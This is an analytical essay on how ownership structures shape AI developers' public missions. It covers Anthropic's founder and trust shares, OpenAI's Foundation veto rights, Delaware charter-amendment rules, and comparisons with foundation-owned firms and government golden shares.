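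Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. When mature companies announced they would give all shares equal votes, their share prices rose an average of 4.4% more than expected. Young companies that did the same gained nothing. This is probably because a founder's knowledge is most valuable while a company is new and outsiders understand it poorly.

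This evidence supports a time limit, often called a sunset clause, that ends extra votes after a set number of years. Cremers and colleagues suggest a limit of at least seven years. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but most took effect only when the controller sold or transferred shares, so a founder could stay in control by keeping them. Class F has the same weakness, because it depends on how many founders remain in the LLC and could last for decades.

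Researchers still disagree about the overall effect of dual-class shares. A review described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) found that dual-class companies had lower valuations but better operating performance than comparable companies. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on value inconclusive, and found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer. These studies measure benefits to investors and don't test whether founders with extra votes keep promises to the public.

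### What a controlling stockholder owes

A stockholder who controls a Delaware company may not use that power to take value from the others. The typical danger is a deal between the company and its controller, such as the company overpaying for another business the controller owns. Judges traditionally made the controller prove that such a deal was entirely fair. Since the legislature changed the statute in 2025, informed approval by either independent directors or the other stockholders has protected most of these deals. A controller who buys out the other stockholders needs both approvals for this protection.

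Otherwise, controllers are largely free to vote as they like and have no general duty to sell. Anthropic's founders could vote against a generous takeover offer because they distrusted the buyer, without having to justify the refusal as a board would.

Controllers have less freedom when they use their votes to change how the company is run. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, Laster held that a controller who does this must not knowingly harm the company or its other stockholders.

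Founder LLC probably counts as a controlling stockholder because it has most of the general votes. Its duties as one would protect Anthropic and its investors, but not the public. The public benefit corporation statute imposes its balancing duty only on directors, so Dario and Daniela Amodei must weigh the public's interests when they act as directors, but not when they help decide how Founder LLC votes.

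### When control helps a mission, and when it does not

The case for founder control rests on investors' impatience. Chemmanur and Jiao, whose theory Adams and Ferreira summarise, consider a founder who must choose between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If investors can replace the founder, the founder may choose the quick project. Giving the founder extra votes removes that pressure, but it also lets an incompetent or lazy founder stay.

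The theory extends to a mission. An AI developer that delays a model for safety may report poor sales long before anyone can tell whether the delay prevented an accident. Founders who hold a majority of the votes can continue the delay despite poor sales, but they can also rush the model out, and stockholders who consider that reckless cannot replace them.

Investors sometimes push for more caution, as some did at Meta. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story, notes that Meta had for years resisted activist stockholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. Other stockholders might have rejected the activists' proposals anyway, but Zuckerberg's voting majority meant he never had to persuade them.

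Musk's control of xAI did not preserve its public purpose either, although he had the power to keep it a benefit corporation. He has also asked for more control of Tesla, which has one class of shares, because he did not want to risk "building a robot army here and then being ousted". The same argument would equally support giving control to a founder with a dangerous plan.

Founder control does not reliably prevent a sale. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. About half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as among comparable companies. A founder with most of the votes can block a sale or approve one, so a buyer has fewer people to convince.

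### What restrains Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's structure has three features that could reduce these risks: seven people share the votes, they have promised to give away most of their wealth, and the trust chooses most of the board.

Sharing votes among the seven founders protects the company if one of them changes their mind about the mission. Dario Amodei, for example, would need three others to agree to abandon it. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, which suggests that they take their shared views seriously. But members of a close group can also all make the same mistake. Two of the founders are siblings who run the company, and founders who work under them may find it awkward to vote against them.

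The deadlock rule could also leave the mission unprotected when the mission is under the most strain. If a costly safety measure needed a stockholder vote and the founders split over it, the decision would pass to Class A holders, including the investors whose pressure Class F is meant to counter.

The giving pledges reduce the founders' personal interest in profit. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. Giving away 80% would leave each with roughly $4 billion. If a safety delay cut the company's value by $10 billion, the seven founders would together lose about $1 billion now, but only about $200 million after the gifts.

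People who plan to give shares to charity still have a reason to want a high share price. A 10% rise would add about $1.7 billion to what each founder could donate, and a founder could sincerely see faster growth as a way to do more good. A public pledge also does not normally give anyone the right to sue if the donor delays or changes the plan.

The gifts would also widen the gap between the founders' votes and their financial stake. That should worry ordinary investors, since Cremers and colleagues found that the later discount was concentrated in companies where this gap had grown. The wider gap may help the mission, because founders with little to lose financially can be more cautious, though it does not ensure that they will be.

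The trust's power to choose most of the board is the most important restraint, and nobody has comparable power at Meta or SpaceX. The founders cannot use Class F to remove the trust's four directors.

But the trust already prevented investors from choosing a majority of the board before Class F existed. Without Class F, investors could have elected three directors, still a minority. The founders' votes are therefore most useful to the mission as a veto over mergers and charter changes, including changes that would weaken the trust.

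## How can the safeguards be amended or removed?

In Delaware, a company's board and the holders of a majority of the votes can together rewrite almost any charter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added vetoes. The OpenAI Foundation can block the most important changes, but its board can also vote to give up control. Anthropic's trust can veto changes to its own share, though other people have had ways to change the trust itself.

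### Changing a charter in Delaware

The directors start an amendment by passing a resolution that proposes it, and the stockholders then vote on it. If the directors refuse, stockholders who want the change must first elect new directors.

Approval normally requires a majority of all outstanding votes, not just those cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 80% of the votes take part, supporters need more than 62.5% of the votes cast.

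A class of shares gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. Anthropic's trust holds the only Class T share, so it can veto an amendment that weakens that share. But judges read this rule narrowly. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that non-voting stockholders of Fox and Snap had no separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits, because the right to sue was not special to their class.

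A charter can also require a supermajority for particular changes. Stockholders can repeal such a clause only by the same supermajority, so they can't abolish a two-thirds rule with a bare majority and then make the change they wanted.

A merger can get around these protections, because it can replace the old charter and normally needs only board approval and a majority of the votes. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Avatex's preferred stockholders were entitled to a separate vote on a merger that would have wiped out their rights, because their charter expressly covered changes made through a merger. In 1989, stockholders whose charter lacked those words had lost a similar case.

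Companies can also leave Delaware, after which the new state's law governs the directors' duties. Until 2022, converting directly into another state's corporation required the consent of every stockholder. It now takes a board resolution and a majority of the votes. Tesla used this route to move to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package.

### Joining and leaving the PBC form

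When Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, an ordinary company needed approval from 90% of every class of its shares, including non-voting shares, to become one, and a two-thirds vote to change back. In 2015 the legislature lowered the requirement for becoming one to two thirds of the voting shares, and in 2020 it abolished both special requirements. A company can now adopt or drop the form with the approval of its board and a simple majority shareholder vote.

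The 90% rule had let small groups of stockholders block a company from becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), so there was a good reason to relax it. But the 2020 change also removed the main legal obstacle to abandoning a public benefit. A PBC that wants to make it harder to give up that status has to write a supermajority vote requirement into its charter, and few publicly traded PBCs have done so.

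### Removing OpenAI's safeguards

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N

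The last of these expressly covers changes made through a merger, which closes the gap that the Avatex case exposed.

The list does not expressly include the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The Foundation could block a repeal if the rule is in the charter's article on the mission. Otherwise, it would have to argue that the repeal particularly harmed Class N. The Foundation could also dismiss the directors who proposed the repeal.

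OpenAI's other investors therefore cannot remove these safeguards on their own, even though they hold about 74% of the common stock. But the Foundation's approval rights and its power to appoint the company's directors last only as long as it holds Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares. If that board acts by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could surrender control of the company, and all six could also sit on the company's board.

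Those directors would still owe their loyalty to the mission. If they gave up control for nothing or for too little money, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue them. This duty is probably the strongest legal obstacle to giving up control, because no stockholder or outside body has to approve the decision.

The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in Class N's rights, or moving either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts. Surrendering Class N would presumably count as a change of control, though the clause does not name it. Changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no minimum period.

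An attorney general who objected after receiving notice could not veto the change and would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Three weeks is not long to prepare a case about a company this complicated, since Delaware's review of the recapitalization took about a year.

The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot cancel it alone. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without asking a judge or the legislature. Delaware's conditions would remain, since Jennings imposed them separately. One observer told Fortune (2026) "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. They could realistically agree, since OpenAI has already persuaded them once to accept a structure that gave the charity less control than before.

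### Removing Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the trust's special share by amending its charter when it closed a funding round in 2023, as it explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In a post that year for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the outside lawyers who designed the trust described three ways to change the arrangement. One is for the trustees and stockholders to agree to a change. Another was for the trustees and directors to agree, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so this option is no longer available.

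The third way was for a large enough supermajority of stockholders to act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority was to rise as the company gained experience with the trust and as its technology became more powerful.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, describes the vote that Anthropic's charter then required to change the trust's rights. It reports that one way to meet the requirement included majorities of both the founders' voting shares and the first series of preferred stock. The requirement was due to change in November 2025, a year after the last step in the trust's growth.

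The same post reported that an amendment also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. On a seven-member board, that would mean six votes, so any two of the trust's four directors could block a change.

By September 2026 the charter had no provision that let stockholders override the trust, according to loops. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement. Both descriptions could then be true, because stockholders might have been unable to take the share from the trust but able to change the trust itself. Changing the trust would have much the same effect as taking the share if it brought in new trustees or gave the existing ones new instructions.

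These rules made Anthropic's special share harder to give up than OpenAI's. The OpenAI Foundation can surrender Class N by a vote of its own board, but Anthropic's trustees could not convert Class T without the stockholders' approval.

The new structure seems to have moved power over the trust from investors towards the founders and employees. The summary of each class's votes that opens Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) includes no investor supermajority for changing the trust. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes the employees' Class E stock as voting on "specified protections".

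Even if the old failsafe is still in force, the founders' Class F share may have changed who can use it. If the failsafe's threshold is measured in general votes, no supermajority is possible without the founders' 50.1%. If it is measured in ordinary shares, excluding Class F, investors might still be able to use it.

Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses it. If someone not bound by the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to the filing as reported in a Reuters story on KSL. This protection is weak because the new holder could elect directors who gave the public benefit little weight.

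### What happens when Class F ends

The founders can use Class F to block any amendment that would cancel it, so Class F will probably end only when too few founders remain in the LLC.

Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and only one group facing election each year. A seven-member board would split into groups of three, two and two, so nobody could replace a majority at a single annual meeting. KSL notes that companies once commonly used this structure, called a staggered board, to resist hostile takeovers.

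As long as the trust elects four directors, the staggered board adds little protection, because other stockholders can elect only three. The staggered board would become important if the trust also lost its share, because a hostile buyer with a majority of the votes would then have to win two annual elections to control the board. That would give the existing directors at least a year to negotiate or look for another buyer.

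A staggered board can also protect directors from the people who chose them. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust will need an exception in the charter to keep its power to remove its directors for ignoring the mission.

### Which coalitions could win a vote?

Suppose an AI developer is a PBC in which the founders hold 15% of the votes, employees hold 15%, two technology companies that supply computing power hold 30% between them, and other investors hold 40%. These figures are invented, but they resemble the ownership of a developer that has raised a lot of money. Assume that each share has one vote, everyone votes, and the board is willing to propose the amendment.

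| Coalition | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two thirds | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies and half the other investors | 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Founders, employees and technology companies | 60% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Technology companies and all other investors | 70% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the founders | 85% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

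Under the default rule, the technology companies need only slightly more than half of the other investors to abandon the PBC form. With a two-thirds clause, they would need nearly all of those investors, or some support from the founders and employees. With an 85% threshold, a single defector could let the founders block the change. The change would also fail if a quarter of the other investors didn't vote, because the coalition against the founders would then have only 75%.

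Now suppose this company had a charity with the same consent rights as OpenAI's. Even if the technology companies and other investors combined their 70%, they could not change the mission without the approval of a majority of the charity's directors.

If the company instead had a Class F share like Anthropic's, the ordinary shares together would carry 49.9% of the votes. The same investors' share of the vote would fall from 70% to about 35%. The founders would have 50.1% from Class F and about 7.5% from their ordinary shares, enough to pass an amendment even if every other stockholder opposed it.

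The board would still have to propose the amendment. If the founders controlled three of seven seats and a trust controlled four, the founders would have to persuade at least one of the trust's directors. On these assumptions, four founders who agreed with one another could direct the LLC's vote, and with the support of four directors they could end the company's PBC status, provided that the charter sets no higher threshold for doing so and gives the trust no separate vote.

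### How hard should removal be?

A safeguard that investors can easily remove will protect the public only while it costs investors little. Dammann's point about takeovers applies here, since a costly mission makes the company more valuable to someone who can end the mission. Directors and trustees may also give in before investors act if they know that investors have the votes to overrule them.

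But a safeguard that nobody can remove may protect bad decisions. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. If they became careless or used their power for a private cause, the public could not vote them out. A stockholder could sue them for breaking the trust's rules, but not for poor judgment alone. The 2023 failsafe gave investors a way to respond, but investors also have the most to gain from weakening the trust.

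Some amendments are necessary to preserve a safeguard. Anthropic's trust was originally supposed to elect three of five directors. If the board had grown to seven and the trust had kept only three seats, the trust would have lost its majority, so Anthropic raised the number to four. A charter that nobody could amend would have prevented that correction, or kept the board too small for a much larger company.

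A high threshold is therefore a crude solution, because it makes a safeguard as hard to repair as to remove. Who has to consent matters more. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to put the mission first, and state officials can challenge them in court. In principle, that makes them better judges of a change than investors, but nine of the eleven also help run the company that might ask for the change. At Anthropic, the founders would help decide how much power the trust should have over them.

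## What do foundation-owned companies outside AI show?

Danish and German founders have been leaving companies to foundations since the nineteenth century, so nonprofit owners have a much longer record outside AI than in it. Foundation-owned companies have mostly been stable and about as profitable as others, but they have tended to grow slowly, using their own earnings. Researchers know more about these companies' finances than about how they treat the public.

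### Votes, dividends and supervisors

An enterprise foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and holds a controlling stake in a business. The founder gives it shares and cannot take them back. Its charter usually requires it to preserve the company and to spend the dividends on a cause such as research or art. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) explains that most foundation boards choose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees do the same. At the Carlsberg Foundation, however, Denmark's Royal Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the board.

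| Company | Who has the votes | Who has the economic stake |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, 77% | The Foundation, about 28%; other stockholders, the rest |
| Carlsberg (beer) | Carlsberg Foundation, about three quarters | The foundation, about 30%; other stockholders, the rest |
| Bosch (car parts and tools) | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a partnership of trustees, 93% | Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, about 94% |
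| Zeiss (optics) | Carl Zeiss Foundation, 100% | The same foundation, 100% |

Foundations receive money mainly as dividends, which depend on their economic stake, not their votes. The two Danish foundations, like Zuckerberg at Meta, hold shares with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can therefore outvote all other shareholders, although it receives about 28% of each dividend.

Bosch separates voting rights from dividends almost completely, partly for tax reasons. Its home state, Baden-Württemberg, has been strict about granting tax exemptions to charitable foundations that help manage companies they own. The charity therefore collects the dividends, and a separate group of trustees votes.

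A Danish foundation answers to a government agency, the Foundation Authority. The agency can demand any information, appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate, and replace the board, though it rarely does. A foundation needs the agency's approval to change its charter or to take an extraordinary step that might endanger its purpose. California's attorney general has no such veto at OpenAI. But the Danish agency enforces only the law and the foundation's charter, so it cannot overrule a business decision just because it considers the decision reckless.

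In Germany, the states supervise foundations and must approve their charters, which are then very hard to change. Robert Bosch Stiftung avoids this supervision because, despite its name, it is legally a company.

The United States has few enterprise foundations because Congress made them impractical in 1969. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the tax on any excess can reach 200% of its value. Congress feared that foundations would neglect charity to run businesses. In 2018 it exempted foundations that own all of a company and receive all its profits, but a company with outside investors cannot qualify. The limit does not apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

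### Survival, managers and profits

The most detailed evidence on stability comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others.

That comparison overstates the survival advantage of foundation ownership. Founders often create a foundation decades after starting the company, so companies that fail early never have the chance to become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among older companies. Of the ordinary companies that reached age 30, about 80% were gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

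Foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt. Thomsen and colleagues found that equity financed 11 percentage points more of their assets, after adjusting for size, industry and profitability. About seven fewer senior managers left each year for every 100 companies. That difference disappeared after a year of losses, so the foundations do not seem to have been protecting failing managers. Family-owned companies were more similar to foundation-owned ones, and were no more likely to close or be taken over.

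The evidence on profits is less consistent. Thomsen reviews a study of Danish companies from 2000 to 2012 in which large foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned lower returns than their peers. Sales at foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% at other companies. At those rates, a company without a foundation owner would have about 24% more sales after 12 years than a foundation-owned one that started at the same size.

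*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares an international sample of 97 publicly traded foundation-owned companies with similar companies between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10% for the others. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets.

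These companies may have done well because their founders chose foundations for businesses that were already strong. Schröder and Thomsen accept that the choice was not random, but point out that the foundations had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, longer than any founder could foresee. This only partly answers the objection, because their sample excludes companies that failed or left foundation ownership before 2001. Britain's Wellcome Trust, for example, gave up control of its drug company in 1995, when Glaxo bought it.

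Kuhn and Thomsen ran a better test by following companies in Denmark as they changed owners. Companies that moved to foundation ownership performed no differently afterwards from similar companies that did not. Foundation ownership itself therefore probably does little to raise or lower profits.

The researchers also have financial ties to the institutions they study. The Carlsberg Foundation and several others helped pay for the international study, and Copenhagen Business School lists Thomsen as holding a chair that the Novo Nordisk Foundation endowed. German studies by other economists are less favourable to foundation ownership. In one that Thomsen reviews, share prices rose at announcements of reductions in foundations' stakes (22 cases) but did not fall significantly at announcements of increases (30 cases).

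It is also unclear whether a charitable purpose lowers profitability. In *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, Block, Jarchow and colleagues studied 136 companies and found that those under charitable foundations earned 3 percentage points less on their assets than those under foundations that support the founder's family. They suggest that this is because charities' boards know less about business. Schröder and Thomsen found the opposite pattern in profit margins across countries.

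Little of this research concerns conduct. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that publicly traded foundation-owned companies scored higher than similar companies on environmental and social measures, kept up that work during the financial crisis, and committed to larger emission cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This is encouraging, although such scores are partly based on policies and promises. A foundation that cares about the climate also would not necessarily delay a profitable product.

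### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 how quickly a controlling nonprofit can act. Novo Nordisk's new chief executive was trying to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. According to a company statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, but the Foundation wanted to change the board more extensively. The board recognised that the Foundation had most of the votes and called a shareholders' meeting.

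On November 14, Novo Nordisk (2025) recorded the result, 24 days after announcing the meeting. Seven directors left, including the chair, Helge Lund. Of the directors stockholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, remained. Four directors chosen by employees also stayed.

The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who also chaired the Foundation. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against the new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, but neither could affect the outcome.

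The Novo Nordisk Foundation could dismiss Novo Nordisk's directors without dismissing its own leaders, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has since moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement, with Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company. According to BioSpace, he said he would stay for two or three years and told investors that having one chair for both was not the "governance that we want for the future".

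The dispute was also about business, and the Foundation acted much as any large stockholder might when a company is falling behind its rivals. Its intervention shows that it can replace a board, but not that it would do so to protect patients if that reduced profits.

### The sale of Hershey that did not happen

The chocolate maker Hershey is the closest American equivalent to a Danish foundation-owned company. Its controlling stockholder is a charitable trust that supports a school for children in need. In 2002 the trust held about 31% of the shares and 77% of the votes.

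That July the trustees announced plans to sell the company and diversify their investments. The news lifted Hershey's shares from $62.50 to $78.30, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and put up signs against the sale, and the school's alumni opposed it too. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. In September the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the plan.

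Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. They conclude that Fisher's intervention harmed the children the trust exists to educate. Some of the lost gain might have come from closing factories, so not all of the stockholders' loss was necessarily a loss to society. But protecting jobs in the town was not the trust's purpose.

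Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls the argument novel and says it reversed basic principles of trust law. If a court accepted it, an attorney general could use a charity's assets to serve almost any popular cause.

The case shows a risk of relying on state officials to protect OpenAI's mission. These officials can stop a sale that a charity's board wants, but they answer to voters in one state, while OpenAI's charity is meant to serve all of humanity. For example, California's right to be notified before OpenAI moves its headquarters matters more to the state's economy than to AI safety.

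### Mozilla's dependence on Google

The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser, so no outside stockholder can push the company to put profit first. Its weakness is its dependence on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox but also makes a competing browser, Chrome. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue, and that about 85% of this came from Google.

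gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) reports that Mozilla spent $496 million that year, and criticises its dependence on one company. Subscriptions and advertising were supposed to reduce that dependence, but income from them fell too. The Foundation itself received $18.6 million in royalties from its businesses for its charitable work, according to Mozilla.

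This dependence has affected the positions Mozilla takes. The US government proposed banning Google's payments for default placement as a remedy for Google's illegal search monopoly. Although Mozilla is a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, it opposed the ban because losing the money could have destroyed Firefox. Its case was reasonable, since closing Firefox would have reduced competition among browsers. In September 2025, the judge let the payments continue but barred exclusive deals.

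A supplier can have the same kind of influence over an AI developer. If a developer depends on one technology company for most of its computing power, that company can threaten to withhold it even if it has no votes. A charity or trust cannot prevent this by choosing the board. The developer needs several suppliers, or contracts that guarantee its supply even when it delays a product.

### Patagonia's two owners

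In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, transferred all of the company's shares to a trust and a nonprofit. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received the 2% of the stock that carries all the votes. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage, received the nonvoting 98%. Patagonia promises in *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose” instead of “going public”* that every dollar the business does not reinvest will be paid out as a dividend to protect the planet.

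The trust approves appointments to Patagonia's board and changes to its charter. Family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust, so Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinards had given away the profits but kept control. That is accurate, but giving away the profits removed their financial reason to misuse that control. The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy* cites estimates that Patagonia is worth $3 billion and makes about $100 million in annual profit.

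Like Anthropic's trust, Patagonia's arrangement gives votes to people who have no claim on the profits. But Patagonia could promise all its spare profits to a cause because the family owned the whole company, whereas Anthropic has sold shares to investors who expect its profits for themselves.

### Veto shares and locked assets

Patagonia's structure is one form of steward-ownership, in which people tied to a company's purpose keep the votes and nobody can freely take out the profits. A smaller company can achieve something similar with a private veto share. The people running the business might keep 99% of the votes and give an independent foundation the other 1%, plus a veto over selling the company or changing its ownership rules. The foundation receives no profits and does not manage the business. The German search engine Ecosia adopted this structure in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation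 holding the veto.

A veto share would address one weakness of the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, because its holder need not be an investor, founder or director of the company. But the holder could only block changes, and could not halt a dangerous release unless the company's rules expressly allowed it. The holder could also become careless or agree to a bad change.

Germany has been considering a separate legal form for such companies, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. The governing parties promised it in their 2025 coalition agreement, and the justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) set out a plan in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). The asset lock would be permanent, members could not take profits out, and the company would get no special tax treatment. Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset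 lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)* adds that members could not freely sell their membership or leave it to their heirs.

Supporters of a proposed German company form with permanently locked assets want owners to act as trustees who develop a company but do not treat it as personal wealth. The German Bar Association objects that such companies would struggle to raise money and that the lock could keep a business from passing to an owner who would run it better (Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026). The auditors' institute, IDW (2026), considers a new form unnecessary. A motion in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, called for a bill as soon as possible, but in early September the notaries' association still described the proposal as a framework concept (Deutscher Notarverein's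 *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026).

### What an AI developer could copy

A full asset lock would leave an AI developer dependent on loans, donations and its own earnings. Ordinary enterprise foundations are more flexible, but Thomsen and colleagues warn that the form suits companies that can fund much of their own growth. Bosch and Zeiss could expand over generations, but an AI developer that waited for its profits to accumulate would fall behind its rivals before it could afford its next model.

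A foundation can let its company raise outside money if it protects its own votes. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares until 2007, when the foundation changed the requirement to 25% of the shares and 51% of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue stock to help buy its British rival Scottish & Newcastle. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T shares go further, because they keep their power over the board however many ordinary shares the company sells.

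The easiest features to copy are separate boards and a stronger supervisor. OpenAI could appoint more Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, without giving up any investment. A supervisor like Denmark's would require legislation, but it could regularly inspect charities or trusts and block harmful changes to their charters.

Drug companies are also partly comparable to AI developers. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership was more strongly associated with good financial results in the life sciences, where customers have trouble judging quality. An AI model's users cannot easily check its safety either, so they may value an owner with less reason to skimp on it. But a drug company also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, and that requirement probably protects patients more than the choice of owner does.

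An AI developer should be cautious about copying the typical foundation's goal. Enterprise foundations exist largely to keep a company alive, and researchers count their companies' survival as a success. A developer's public mission may require it to abandon its most valuable product or to stop competing altogether, a possibility the OpenAI Charter covers. A foundation with a duty to preserve the company would have a reason to resist either step.

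## What can a government do with a golden share?

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions or appoint a director without owning much of the company. Most holders are governments that want to keep jobs, headquarters or strategic assets in the country, but some are private foundations, such as the Purpose Foundation, which holds one in Ecosia. No American AI developer has disclosed issuing a golden share, although politicians in Washington spent much of 2026 discussing government stakes in OpenAI and its rivals.

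### Britain's £1 shares

Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s. To stop unwelcome buyers from taking over the most strategic ones, it often kept a single special share with a face value of £1. The share carried no ordinary votes, but the company could not change certain rules without the government's consent. Those rules might limit any one investor to 15% of the shares, bar the sale of major assets or require a British chief executive.

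Ministers did not always use their veto. BP took over the oil company Britoil in 1988 after giving the government assurances about its business in Scotland. The next year the government gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar early, which let Ford buy the company. The shares gave ministers a strong bargaining position, but what the public got from it depended on what ministers wanted at the time.

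Governments still create golden shares. Britain obtained one in Royal Mail in April 2025, when the Czech company EP Group bought the postal service, according to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). The British government can use the share to veto moving Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residence.

### What the European Court of Justice allowed

The European Union's treaties protect the free movement of capital, including the right of investors to buy shares in companies in other member states. From 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down golden shares in several countries. It reasoned that investors will hesitate to buy into a company if a government can block their purchase or overrule them afterwards. In 2003 it rejected Britain's argument that its golden share in the airport operator BAA was an ordinary company law arrangement.

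The court accepted public security and a reliable energy supply as possible grounds for a veto, but not economic aims such as choosing a strong business partner for a privatised company. Even with an accepted reason, a government had to show that its veto went no further than necessary.

On the same day in June 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share rules and upheld Belgium's, which put tighter limits on the minister. France required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed certain thresholds, and did not say how the minister would decide. Belgium's minister could oppose only certain decisions about gas networks and energy policy, had to act within a short deadline, and had to give reasons that a judge could review.

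In 2010, Portugal's government used a golden share to stop Portugal Telecom from selling its stake in a Brazilian mobile company to Spain's Telefónica, although most stockholders had voted for the sale. The European Court of Justice ruled against the golden share about a week later, and the sale went ahead that month at a higher price.

A French golden share in Mistral would face the same test. Keeping a hostile state from acquiring Mistral's most capable models would probably count as public security, but keeping its jobs in Paris would not.

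### The president's share in U.S. Steel

American law has no equivalent rule, and the United States government took a powerful golden share in 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt, and President Joe Biden had blocked the deal on national security grounds. Donald Trump allowed it in June 2025 after the companies accepted a national security agreement. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, list what the government can block:

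- cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028
- a change of U.S. Steel's name or headquarters, or a move of its legal home abroad
- transfers of jobs or production out of the country
- significant purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign suppliers

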